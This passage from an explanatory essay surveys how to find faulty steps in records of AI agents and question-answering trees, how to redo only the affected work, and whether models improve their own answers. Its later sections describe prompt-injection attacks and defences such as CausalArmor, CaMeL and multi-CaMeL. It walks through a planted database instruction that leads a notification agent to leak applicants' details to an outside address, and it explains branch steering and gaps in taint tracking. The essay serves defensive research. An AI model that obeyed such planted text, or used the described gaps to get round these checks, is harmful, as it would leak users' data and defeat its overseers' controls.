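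Qi and colleagues then built a system, TrajDebug, that divides the inspection into smaller jobs. At each step, a model looks for a wrong statement or action, and it must quote both the error and the instruction or earlier fact it contradicts. This is close to an inference check, because the evidence is in the record. The system then checks whether the agent later corrected each error and whether the error affected the outcome. Finally, a model picks the critical step from the errors that remain.

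With the same underlying model, this raised average accuracy from 25.7% to 34.1%. TrajDebug's way of shortening the history, which keeps nearby steps in detail and summarises distant ones, was especially important. When the researchers cut the history off instead, average accuracy on the customer-service and coding runs fell from 38.6% to 17.6%.

An inspector may also want to find every error in a record. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 records of agents searching for information or repairing software, in which annotators marked 841 errors. Models had to locate each error and name its type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18.3% of the errors in the information-search records and 5.0% in the software records. Three of the eight models could not fit the software records into their context windows. Nearly all the models scored zero at recognising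 context-handling failures, in which an agent loses track of information or instructions it received earlier.

These models are now old, but the scoring method has a weakness that also applies to newer ones. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines TRAIL's location score as the share of reported errors whose location matches an annotated one. An inspector could report one obvious error, miss four others, and still score 100%. *CodeTracer* (2026) uses a measure that also counts missed errors, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 16.2% by this measure on coding runs when it worked without extra tools.

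### What the scores measure

A model can also score well without checking one step against another. In an example from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), an agent in a text game announces that a book is ready to be placed. To see the error, an inspector has to compare this with an earlier step, where the agent noted that the book was not there. Xu and Gao asked whether high scores required such comparisons, which are close to inference checks.

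*Who&When Pro* is a collection of 12,326 failed runs, which were made by replaying successful runs up to some point and then injecting an error. In 311 runs from one agent system, a simple classifier that looked at the words of each step separately, without comparing steps, found the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%.

These runs contained another clue. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after the error, as a side effect of the injection. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs reached at least 99.7% accuracy, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added relevant reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, so they probably relied much less on the clue.

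This is a reason to be careful with inspectors trained on artificial faults, but it doesn't show that such training is useless. *AgenTracer* describes a small model, trained partly on injected errors, that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Zhao and colleagues used a part of Who&When in which the failures occurred naturally, so a clue left by injection would not help there.

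Natural failures are also a better guide for choosing an inspector. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that saw only the words of the current step, using another benchmark, AFTraj. Each found 82 of 163 faults. On the 55 natural failures, however, GPT-4.1 found 54.5% and the classifier found 20.0%. They tied overall because a large share of the errors in the test were injected.

The position of a step can also be a clue. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. On three sets of failures, always picking the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up early, and the step labeled as the error was where they stopped. The researchers replayed 596 failures to look for an action that had put the goal out of reach and found one in only 66 (11.1%). On failures with such an action, picking the last step did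 little better than chance.

In the other 530 failures, the agent could still have reached the goal when it stopped. The fault in these cases is an omission, like that of the worker who never asked about flights. An inspector could reasonably point to where the agent gave up or to an earlier misunderstanding that led it to give up. Much of one model's apparent error came from this difference in how the decisive step is defined. When Naagarajan and Streif told the model to treat the point of giving up as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

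*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that inspectors should return a set of plausible faulty steps, with a reason for each, and attributes most of the models' poor reputation to benchmarks that accept only one answer. That explanation is plausible for omissions and for the long coding runs, where annotators disagreed more often. It is less convincing for the customer-service runs that Qi and colleagues studied, where annotators agreed almost perfectly, yet the best model, asked directly, found the faulty step in only 52.5% of runs.

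Most of these tests also start with a run already known to have failed. Otherwise, the inspector must first decide whether the run failed. Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter model whether each run had failed, and it answered yes for 99% of them. They had more success with a detector that compares an agent's internal activations with those from successful runs. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of good runs and 5% of all runs fail, only a quarter of its alerts are real failures.

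### Tracing dependencies and running tests

A record that shows which steps relied on which others allows a search closer to Shapiro's. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts at the step where the failure becomes visible, much as a search of a tree starts at the wrong answer at the top. It then traces errors back through the dependencies between steps and tests the candidate steps by considering what would have happened without them.

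Tools can make truth checks easier. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a system in which the inspecting model can run the code and its tests rather than judge from the text alone. The best version came close to human performance at identifying the kind of cause behind a failure, with an agreement score of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. Identifying the kind of cause is easier than finding the step at fault. Running code helped some models more than others, and weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task.

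An imprecise diagnosis may still be useful. Qi and colleagues gave an agent a diagnosis of each failed run and let it try the task again. Its average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with TrajDebug's diagnoses, and to 87.3% with diagnoses from a model simply asked to find the critical step. TrajDebug's more careful search therefore added 1.6 percentage points. Because the agent repeated only the tasks it had failed, its success rate could not fall, and some of the gain may have come from the second attempt alone.

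A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers collected diagnoses from a third of the tasks and added them to the agent's instructions for the rest. TrajDebug's diagnoses raised success by 4.5 to 6.6 points on the three sets of tasks. The simpler diagnoses raised it by 3.9 points on retail tasks, made no difference on coding, and lowered it by 3.0 points on airline tasks.

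## Correcting an answer after a fault is found

Once an inspector has traced the wrong product to the reply 25,095, somebody has to replace that reply. The top worker has already used the number, so the system also has to redo the steps that relied on it, but the reflect command doesn't replace the reply or redo those steps.

Ought proposes persistent workspaces, which stay open after the first reply. The system keeps showing each workspace to new workers, who can make a small improvement or pass. A workspace can start with the reply "I don't know" and improve from there. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* puts persistence in the first stage of a practical system and reflection in the third, because recursive question-answering is hard for people when every reply is final, and persistence leaves each worker with less responsibility.

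### Redoing only what depended on the fault

When a worker changes a reply, the system passes the new reply to the parent workspace and marks the parent as stale, which means somebody needs to look at it again. When a worker rewords a sub-question, the workspace that answers it also becomes stale. The multiplication example needs both kinds of update.

| What a worker changes | What becomes stale |
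|---|---|
| The reply for 50 × 5019, from 25,095 to 250,950 | The top workspace |
| The third sub-question in the top workspace, which now adds 250,950 instead of 25,095 | The workspace for the addition |
| The reply to the addition, from 1,535,814 to 1,761,669 | The top workspace again |
| The final reply, from 1,535,814 to 1,761,669 | Nothing |

Nobody has to redo 300 × 5019. The saving is much larger in the ten-level tree with 1,023 workspaces, where correcting a fault in a bottom-row workspace may involve only that workspace and the nine above it. But if the top worker used the answer to her first sub-question to write her second, the 511 workspaces in the second branch may need redoing too.

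Updating can also stop early. Suppose a worker corrects the train fare in the travel example from £60 to £55. The bus still costs £25, so the recommendation stays the same and nothing above it becomes stale.

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, use a stricter rule. Their system gives each step an identity, computed from its instructions, its inputs and the identities of the steps it relied on. It reuses a stored result only if the identity is unchanged. If a train fare changed, the system would therefore redo every later step that relied on it, whether or not the recommendation changed. This takes more computation, but nobody has to judge whether a change matters.

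This system was compared with AI agents that rewrite a policy memo whenever something changes. When an unrelated part of the work was updated, the system left the memo unchanged in every run, while the agents often added irrelevant material. After a relevant change, all the systems produced a memo that reflected it, but only this system kept all the intermediate documents consistent with one another. The evidence comes from only two tasks.

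The system should keep the old version of everything it redoes, in case the new one is worse. It should also correct its cache. If 40 workspaces reused the reply 25,095, the system can find them by the marks on reused actions and treat their parents as stale.

Some steps can't be redone safely. If a worker booked a train ticket, correcting the fare doesn't cancel the booking. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, a 2026 survey, notes that even a request that timed out may have taken effect, so repeating it could book a second ticket.

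### When the record of dependencies is incomplete

Selective repair works only if the system knows which steps relied on which. Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, tested this with 120 simulated workflows in purchasing, scheduling and resource allocation. A model made a plan of about 15 decisions, and the facts then changed four times. After each change, the model redid either every decision or only those that a dependency map linked to the change. Another model call had generated this map from the facts the planning model had read.

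GPT-6.1 Sol always got the whole plan right when it redid everything. With the map, it redid about a third of the decisions, but it got the whole plan right only 73.3% of the time, and the total cost fell by just 10.2%. When Retinraj supplied a complete map, the model again always got the whole plan right, and the cost was 44% lower, not counting the work of making the map.

The extracted maps often left out alternatives that the planner had never needed to consider. For example, the planner might choose supplier A without reading about B and C. If A later became ineligible, the map would have no link to the facts needed to choose between B and C. A record of every pointer a worker opened would have the same gap.

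Missing links did far more damage than unnecessary ones. On a smaller set of workflows, deleting 30% of the links left no plan entirely correct, and redoing only the decisions directly linked to a change left 9.2% entirely correct. Adding false links left accuracy about the same, although the model had to redo more decisions. A builder who is unsure which decisions are stale is therefore better off marking too many than too few. The survey describes a database method that does this by first deleting everything a change might affect and then restoring whatever still has support.

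Indirect effects are also hard for the memory systems that AI agents use. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), one such system, A-MEM, had to identify which stored items a change had made out of date. It scored 68.9 out of 100 for items one step from the change, 51.6 at two steps, and 35.7 at three or more.

### Choosing the next workspace and paying for the work

In the basic system, it is always clear which workspace is waiting for an action. With persistent workspaces, any of them could be next, and a worker can't choose because she sees only one. Ought leaves open how to make this choice. It suggests that looping over all the workspaces may be enough in theory, though the choice could matter a lot for efficiency.

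A sensible rule for stale workspaces is to start with the lowest. If both 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019 need correcting, the top worker should wait for both, or she may have to revise her reply twice. The rule doesn't help choose among workspaces that aren't stale but might be improved. An inspector with access to the record could make that choice, but this would take more work.

How to budget calls is also unsettled. Ought's best guess is that each sub-question starts with a small budget, which the parent can increase later. An increase marks the sub-question as stale so that someone can use the extra calls. *Networks of Workspaces* expresses little confidence in this scheme. A parent may have used its whole budget by the time an inspector finds a fault, so a builder would probably have to reserve some of it for repairs.

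Ought's third open question is how persistence relates to reliability. If each of 1,023 workers fails 1% of the time, the chance that none of them fails is about 0.003%. Repeatedly improving an answer should help, but only if workers correct more errors than they introduce.

### How revision can make things worse

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. An inspector flags 14 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. Revision corrects half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils half of the flagged right ones. The system gains 7 right answers and loses 4, which leaves 83. If the inspector flags 16 right answers instead of 8, the system loses 8 and ends up with 79, one fewer than it had before revision.

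Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula:

Change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Here A is the share of answers that were right at first, R is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. In the first case, R is 7/20, or 35%, and H is 4/80, or 5%.

A more accurate system has more right answers that revision can spoil. With the same R and H, a system that starts with 95 right answers gains 1.75 and loses 4.75 on average, leaving 92. The break-even accuracy is R / (R + H), which is 87.5% here. Accuracy would also settle at this level if workers revised every answer repeatedly at these rates, so looping over all the workspaces would not be enough to make every answer right. In practice R would probably fall over time, because the easy mistakes get fixed first.

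The old versions are useful because somebody can compare each changed answer with the original. Suppose that, in the case that ended with 79 correct answers, this person picks the right version three times out of four. The system then keeps about 5 of its 7 corrections and 2 of its 8 new mistakes, and ends with about 83 correct answers.

### People repairing a program from its traces

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how people at Ought used ICE traces to repair programs that answer questions about scientific papers. They ran a simple program on papers for which they had the correct answers and used the traces to find which step had failed. They then improved that step, for example by splitting it up or giving it more context, and ran the program again.

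The starting program picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it. Accuracy on held-out test papers rose on every task.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a medical trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each trial | 55% | 86% |
| Describe how well participants followed the treatment | 53% | 70% |
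| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The diagnoses were often specific. In all 14 trials where the first program wrongly reported no placebo, the selection step had missed the clearest passage. The repaired program asked about every paragraph and combined the answers. For the question about following the treatment, accuracy rose to 77% when the researchers gave the answering step the right paragraphs. The remaining errors had to come from the answering step, so the researchers worked on that next.

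Some of their repairs made the results worse. Adding a step to remove unneeded paragraphs lowered accuracy on the same question from 61% to 54%, which they could detect only because they had correct answers to compare with. A simple search for words like "placebo" scored 94% at detecting placebos, nearly as well as the repaired program, though it described only 10% of them correctly.

Reppert and colleagues repaired the program, which in effect changes the instructions for every future worker. This is slower than correcting one reply, but the repair can also help with other questions. They developed the method for the last task on medical trials, and it worked on language-processing papers without further repairs.

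### Whether models improve their own answers

A system correcting itself on new questions has no answer key. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. The wrong options in those multiple-choice questions often look plausible, and a request to reconsider may push the model towards one of them.

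Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. Stopping at the right answer makes H zero, so revision can't do harm. The retries that Qi and colleagues gave to failed agents had the same advantage.

Huang and colleagues also found that a simple majority vote was more accurate than a debate between copies of a model when both used nine responses per maths problem (88.2% against 83.0%). This suggests that when an inspector doubts a small step, the system should ask several new workers the same question without showing them the old reply.

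More recent models have the same difficulty when they get no new information. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), people and models took a second look at their answers to a multiple-choice task about mathematical reasoning. People's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1% and GPT-5-mini's fell from 96.8% to 96.4%.

Five older models in the study did detect many of their mistakes. They changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but often to another wrong answer. Even when the researchers told them that an answer was wrong, they found the right one only 17% to 41% of the time, while guessing among the other three options would give 33%. The assumption in the example above that half of the flagged answers are corrected may therefore be optimistic. However, the researchers told these models only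 that the answer was wrong, whereas an inspector who has found the faulty workspace can give the next worker a much smaller question.

Zhang's results for 29 open-weight models are more mixed. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, but some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 answers to school maths problems and made 44 right answers wrong, a gain of 25.5 percentage points. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 answers on a reading task but made 159 right answers wrong.

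Zhang also trained filters to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. On the reading task, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% with a filter. For another model, the filter blocked revisions that would have added 28 points. These results are exploratory, so a builder should test any filter against always revising and never revising.

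### Models trained to correct themselves

Training can make a model better at correcting its own answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports SCoRe, a method that rewarded a model for improving on its first attempt. On competition maths, the rate at which the model fixed wrong answers rose from 9.5% to 14.5%, and the rate at which it spoiled right ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. After training, second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than first attempts, and much of the benefit came from spoiling fewer right answers.

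Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, often reconsider an answer without being asked. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight of them on maths problems. More than 90% of the reconsiderations confirmed the earlier answer, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. These figures leave out mistakes that a model corrected before it first reached an answer.

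Some newer models do better. In *AhaPro* (2026), which uses Chinese picture puzzles, Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones, a net gain of 8.4 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 wrong answers and had no net gain, once the researchers set aside one near-identical answer.

The strongest results come from systems that separate checking from revising. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that ran existing models in a repeated cycle of checking and revision. It solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the Nemotron model to write, check and revise proofs. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad,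 enough for a gold medal.

In each round, two of the models each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give it full marks. Otherwise it selects up to 16 of the best proofs so far and asks for revisions, with the judges' criticisms attached. On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, the accepted proofs from one model working alone were worth 47 points after the first round and 152 after the eighth. The full system went from 91 to 167 in three rounds and then stopped improving. At the olympiad, three of the four proofs that earned full marks came from the first round, before any revision.

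The acceptance rule is strict because accepting a bad proof ends the search for that problem, while a good proof that the judges reject stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it at the end. On a difficult set of 300 proofs, the rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect ones and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 of the 16 judgements would have let through more correct proofs, but also 17.0% of the incorrect ones.

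## Checking the record for manipulation

The worker who replied 25,095 made a mistake, and a second worker with the same question would probably get it right. Manipulation is different because a person or process has selected an input or reply that pushes the answer one way. Ten workers who read the same manipulative text may all go wrong in the same direction, so a majority vote offers little protection. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano therefore separates the problem of coping with group members who occasionally fail by chance from the problem of coping with inputs that make every member fail.

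Manipulation can enter through a document written to steer the reader, or through a worker's misleading sub-answer, whether she intends to mislead or is repeating something that misled her. The system can also manipulate itself, without anyone intending it, by searching through many arguments and keeping the most persuasive. Suppose one draft in 100,000 is highly persuasive for bad reasons. A worker who takes the most convincing of 1,000 drafts has about a 1% chance of having such a draft among them, but if her branch of the tree searches a million, it will almost certainly include one.

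### Tracing a recommendation to its sources

Suppose a village council wants to buy one of two water pumps, A or B. The top worker asks about price and reliability, and the worker handling reliability asks two more questions.

| Question | What the worker opened | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Which pump should we buy? | Nothing | B |
| Which pump costs less? | #1, a price list | They cost the same |
| Which pump is more reliable? | Nothing | B |
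| How did the pumps do in the lab test? | #2, the lab's report | A failed twice, B nine times |
| What do customers report? | #3, a page of online reviews | They prefer B, and the lab has withdrawn its test |

Anyone can post on the review page, and somebody has posted a false claim that the lab withdrew its test. Every workspace passes an inference check, because the last worker accurately reported what the page contains and the worker on reliability was right to ignore a test reported as withdrawn. The inspector would find the problem with a truth check if she happened to know that the lab hadn't withdrawn the test. Otherwise she has to look at how the answer came about.

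She can first check which source each claim rests on. B won because the worker on reliability set the lab test aside, and the worker did that because of the withdrawal, which appears only in #3. When the only source for a claim about a lab is a public web page, it makes sense to call the lab.

Next, the inspector can ask which workspaces depend on untrusted text, which requires a list of the pointers each worker opened. Only one worker opened #3, but her reply passed a claim from it to the worker on reliability, whose reply went to the top. Three of the five workspaces therefore depend on the page. The inspector also has to consider questions that nobody asked. If the worker on reliability had read the reviews first and decided not to ask about the lab test, the page would have removed that branch from the tree, and the branch would have no text to inspect.

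Third, the inspector can check whether there was a large search for persuasive wording. There wasn't one here, since nobody compared more than two pumps. If a worker had requested 1,000 versions of the case for B and passed on the best, the inspector would have reason to discount the worker's reply. But the record covers only the system's own work, so it wouldn't show it if whoever posted the false claim had tried out hundreds of versions elsewhere.

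Finally, the inspector can remove the public page, #3, and rerun the tree. Only the three workspaces that depend on the page need new replies, and the recommendation changes to A. If she removes the lab report instead, the recommendation stays at B. So the recommendation depends on one public page and not at all on the lab's measurements. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because the result would be the same if the lab had in fact withdrawn its test.

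### Measuring influence with reruns

Several defences for AI agents automate a test of this kind. They protect against prompt injection, in which a model reads a document as data but obeys an instruction hidden in it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much each part of an agent's context supports the action it is about to take:

Support of X for action Y = log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without X)

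Here P is the probability that the model chooses the action. Suppose an agent is about to send an email, and the probability of that action is 0.8. Without the user's request the probability would be 0.7, and without a certain web page it would be 0.01. With natural logarithms, the request's support is 0.13 and the page's is 4.38, so the page is the main reason for the email. CausalArmor adjusts these scores for the length of the action's text, then flags any untrusted part whose score is too high relative to the request's. It runs the test only before risky actions, such as sending or writing, and uses a smaller model to measure the scores.

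When CausalArmor flags a page, another model removes the instructions from it. The system also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the page, because the agent could pick up the instructions again from its own notes. The equivalent in a computation tree is to redo every workspace that depended on #3. Kim and colleagues report attack success near zero on two benchmarks, with speed and usefulness close to those of an unprotected agent.

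They also derive an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds:

T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps and M is the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action when there is no untrusted text, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text favours the right action over a harmful one. With 10 steps, 5 harmful actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is 0.2%. With β + γ = 4, it is 92%, which is too high to be reassuring. The formula assumes that the cleaning worked, so a builder can't use it to check whether it did.

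*AgentSentry* (2026) varies both the user's request and the untrusted text. It replays a step in all four combinations of the original request or a fixed substitute with the original text or a cleaned version. If the agent takes the same action with the substitute request but not with the cleaned text, the untrusted text probably caused the action. *AttriGuard* (2026) similarly distinguishes actions that the user's task justifies from actions that depend on untrusted text more than the task warrants.

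That line is harder to draw when a system answers questions. The council wanted a recommendation based on documents, so it is normal for a document to influence it heavily. An inspector would learn more by comparing the documents with one another, as she did with the lab report and the reviews.

Removing one source at a time also fails if a second page repeats the false claim. The recommendation stays at B whichever page she removes, so both look harmless. She can't try every combination, because 20 sources have more than a million. A more practical test would be to group the sources by origin and remove, say, all the public web pages together.

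### When the inspector reads the same text

An inspector who opens #3 to check it for manipulation reads the same text that misled the first worker, and it may mislead the inspector too. The risk is especially high if both are copies of the same model.

She didn't need to open the page to answer any of the four questions about the pumps, because she could use the pointers, the links between workspaces, the sizes of the searches, and the change from B to A. The replies are a weak point, because the last worker's reply repeated a claim from the page. A builder could also put replies from affected workspaces behind pointers, or limit them to a fixed set of options such as "A", "B" and "unclear".

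Someone eventually has to judge what the record contains. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's work, describes the risk that an oddly compelling argument could make a whole group of well-meaning agents behave unpredictably. Christiano's proposed remedy is security amplification, which combines agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

Small questions should leave little room for an attack. Suppose every question has a measurable complexity, and a group can keep splitting questions until the pieces are too simple to split further. Call the complexity of these pieces k₀, and let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on a single worker. If k_A is greater than k₀, the group can break any attack into pieces that are each safe to read. An attacker then needs a more complex attack to affect the group. Repeating the process with groups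 in place of individual workers should raise the required complexity each time.

Christiano tentatively proposes measuring the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a thoughtful person choosing questions at random would choose Q. Half the time, this person thinks of a random question and then picks one of its sub-questions. "When did this happen?" comes up in many investigations, so it counts as simple, while a long argument tailored to one reader is extremely improbable and so counts as complex.

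Suppose 64 equally likely questions, each with 16 sub-questions, all lead to the same sub-question. The chance of reaching it this way is 64 × 1/2 × 1/16 = 2 times the chance of choosing any particular one of the 64, which makes it one bit simpler. With 32 parent questions, the two chances would be equal, so this calculation shows that a sub-question is simpler only if it leaves out more than five bits of information about its parent. Christiano doubts that this is the right definition and expects a better one.

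People could test whether the simple questions are safe. Christiano estimates that one person writing a question every 30 seconds, full time, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. Deliberately looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as choosing questions at random, so testing whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack seems feasible. Christiano would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions, unsafe relying on 10³⁰, and is unsure about the range between. These figures are based on intuition rather than an actual search for attacks.

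### Meta-execution

Christiano proposes meta-execution as a method for splitting questions this finely. Ordinarily, the worker on customer reports sees her question and opens the review page. In meta-execution, a tree of workers chooses each of her actions. Her whole workspace is represented by a pointer, #1, and each worker in the tree opens only the parts she needs. Ought gives an example of how far the content can be divided. #1 might be a question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3, where #2 is a word that starts with letter #4, and #4 is "R".

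For the review page, one worker might find that the question in #1 concerns customers' experience, while another finds that a certain post is about a laboratory. A third, who has seen neither text, decides that a post about a laboratory can't answer a question about customers' experience, so the tree returns the action "Leave out this post". The system carries out that action in the original workspace and then asks what to do next. No worker has read the claim about the withdrawn test in full.

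Meta-execution takes a great deal of work. Suppose a workspace normally requires three actions, and deciding on each one takes a tree of ten workspaces with three actions apiece. Deciding on all three then takes 90 actions. If the system applies meta-execution to those 90 as well, it takes 2,700. Caching avoids some of this work.

Small pieces may not make the whole tree safe. Ought points out that a system with pointers and recursion can carry out any computation, including harmful ones. The workers could follow a bad procedure in steps that each look harmless. Christiano has since concluded that meta-execution can't provide security amplification by itself, though he still finds the general approach plausible.

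Harmful results can occur without an attacker. *Universality and security amplification* describes a worker who asks "What does the user want?" and then asks which behaviour would be best according to the answer. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they make the system pursue a description of the user's wishes as effectively as it can, even if that description is wrong. Workers would need to understand which combinations of questions are dangerous, and Christiano regards this as an unsolved theoretical problem.

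### Low-bandwidth oversight

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes how little a worker could read under these limits. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as she can. A low-bandwidth overseer accepts only inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else on through pointers. A set of 10⁸ inputs covers every two-word sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Even a set of 10³⁰ inputs, which Christiano considers unsafe, covers sequences of only about seven words.

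Because the set of possible inputs is finite, a builder could record the worker's response to every input and replace her with a lookup table. So if no arrangement of lookup tables could perform a task, low-bandwidth workers couldn't either. A fixed set also lets inspectors look for dangerous inputs before the system runs.

Limiting how much each worker sees has a drawback, because people know many things they can't explain in small steps. A good translator reads the whole sentence and relies on a feel for both languages. If each worker sees only a word or two, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may do no better than suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss if the system can still learn to use outside expertise safely, such as a human translator's.

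*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* raises a broader objection to low-bandwidth workers. With high-bandwidth workers, an AI system could learn to reason by copying people, including their common sense. With low-bandwidth workers, people first have to work out explicit methods of reasoning for the system to learn. Low bandwidth could also make some manipulation harder to notice. Someone who reads the entire review page might find it odd that a customer is reporting news about a lab, but a worker who sees only seven words would have no reason to.

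### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies a similar separation to AI agents with much less overhead. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, stores each value with a tag, and checks policies before using a tool. A policy might forbid sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The planner refers to untrusted content much as a worker refers to a pointer, except that the planner can never open it. An instruction hidden in a web page therefore can't add a step to the plan.

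In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on trees of agents that delegate to one another, and found that protecting each agent separately did not fully protect the tree. In one test, a coordinating agent got a summary of job applicants from a database that contained a planted instruction, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The coordinator treated the summary as data but copied it into the text of its request. The notification agent trusted the whole request, so it also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. Copying text from a sub-answer into a new question had removed the label that marked the text as untrusted.

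Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each request into a trusted message and a separate set of variables. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on the output of a tool. They ran five models through 949 test cases with planted instructions. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
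| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test can't show that CaMeL makes the newest models safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since in a large test, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested. The case for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

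The protection makes agents less capable. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a sub-agent couldn't find the requested dates or equipment and returned data for something similar, and the parent's program continued anyway.

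Planning ahead is even harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for situations that might arise. The plans averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for an agent that uses tools such as email and calendars. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

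False data can still determine which of the planned branches runs, an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A question-answering system has a related problem, because its answer is also data. With CaMeL, the council's system would check the price, the lab test and the reviews exactly as planned, but it could still recommend B. An inspector could at least see from the tags that the recommendation depended on the review page.

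Tags can miss dependencies. Suppose the program recommends A by default and changes to B if the reviews on the page favour B. When the reviews favour A, the line that makes the change never runs, so the recommendation keeps its trusted tag even though the page determined the outcome. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this gap in CaMeL's tracking. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that tags which follow data but don't account for branching are not enough for every plan, and notes that CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to close the gap. Removing the page and rerunning the program wouldn't reveal the dependency, because the recommendation would still be A. The inspector would have to substitute a page that favours B.

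### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought tested whether people who see only small pieces of a text can recognise a persuasive but false argument, a question CaMeL doesn't address. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read only part of the review, at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read all of it gave different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer.

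The judge could ask the experts up to six questions before deciding. Each question produced two new answers, one honest and one malicious, and a different judge chose between them in the same way. The experts could not misquote the review, so the judges could rely on the quotations.

These experiments didn't show that judges could reliably find the honest answer. Ought had hoped good strategies would emerge as people played, but they mostly didn't, and even skilled participants made careless mistakes. The trees also became very large. One extreme case involved 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and still had no final decision after more than two months. Ought then let the two experts agree to explore only one branch and began testing smaller parts of the process separately.

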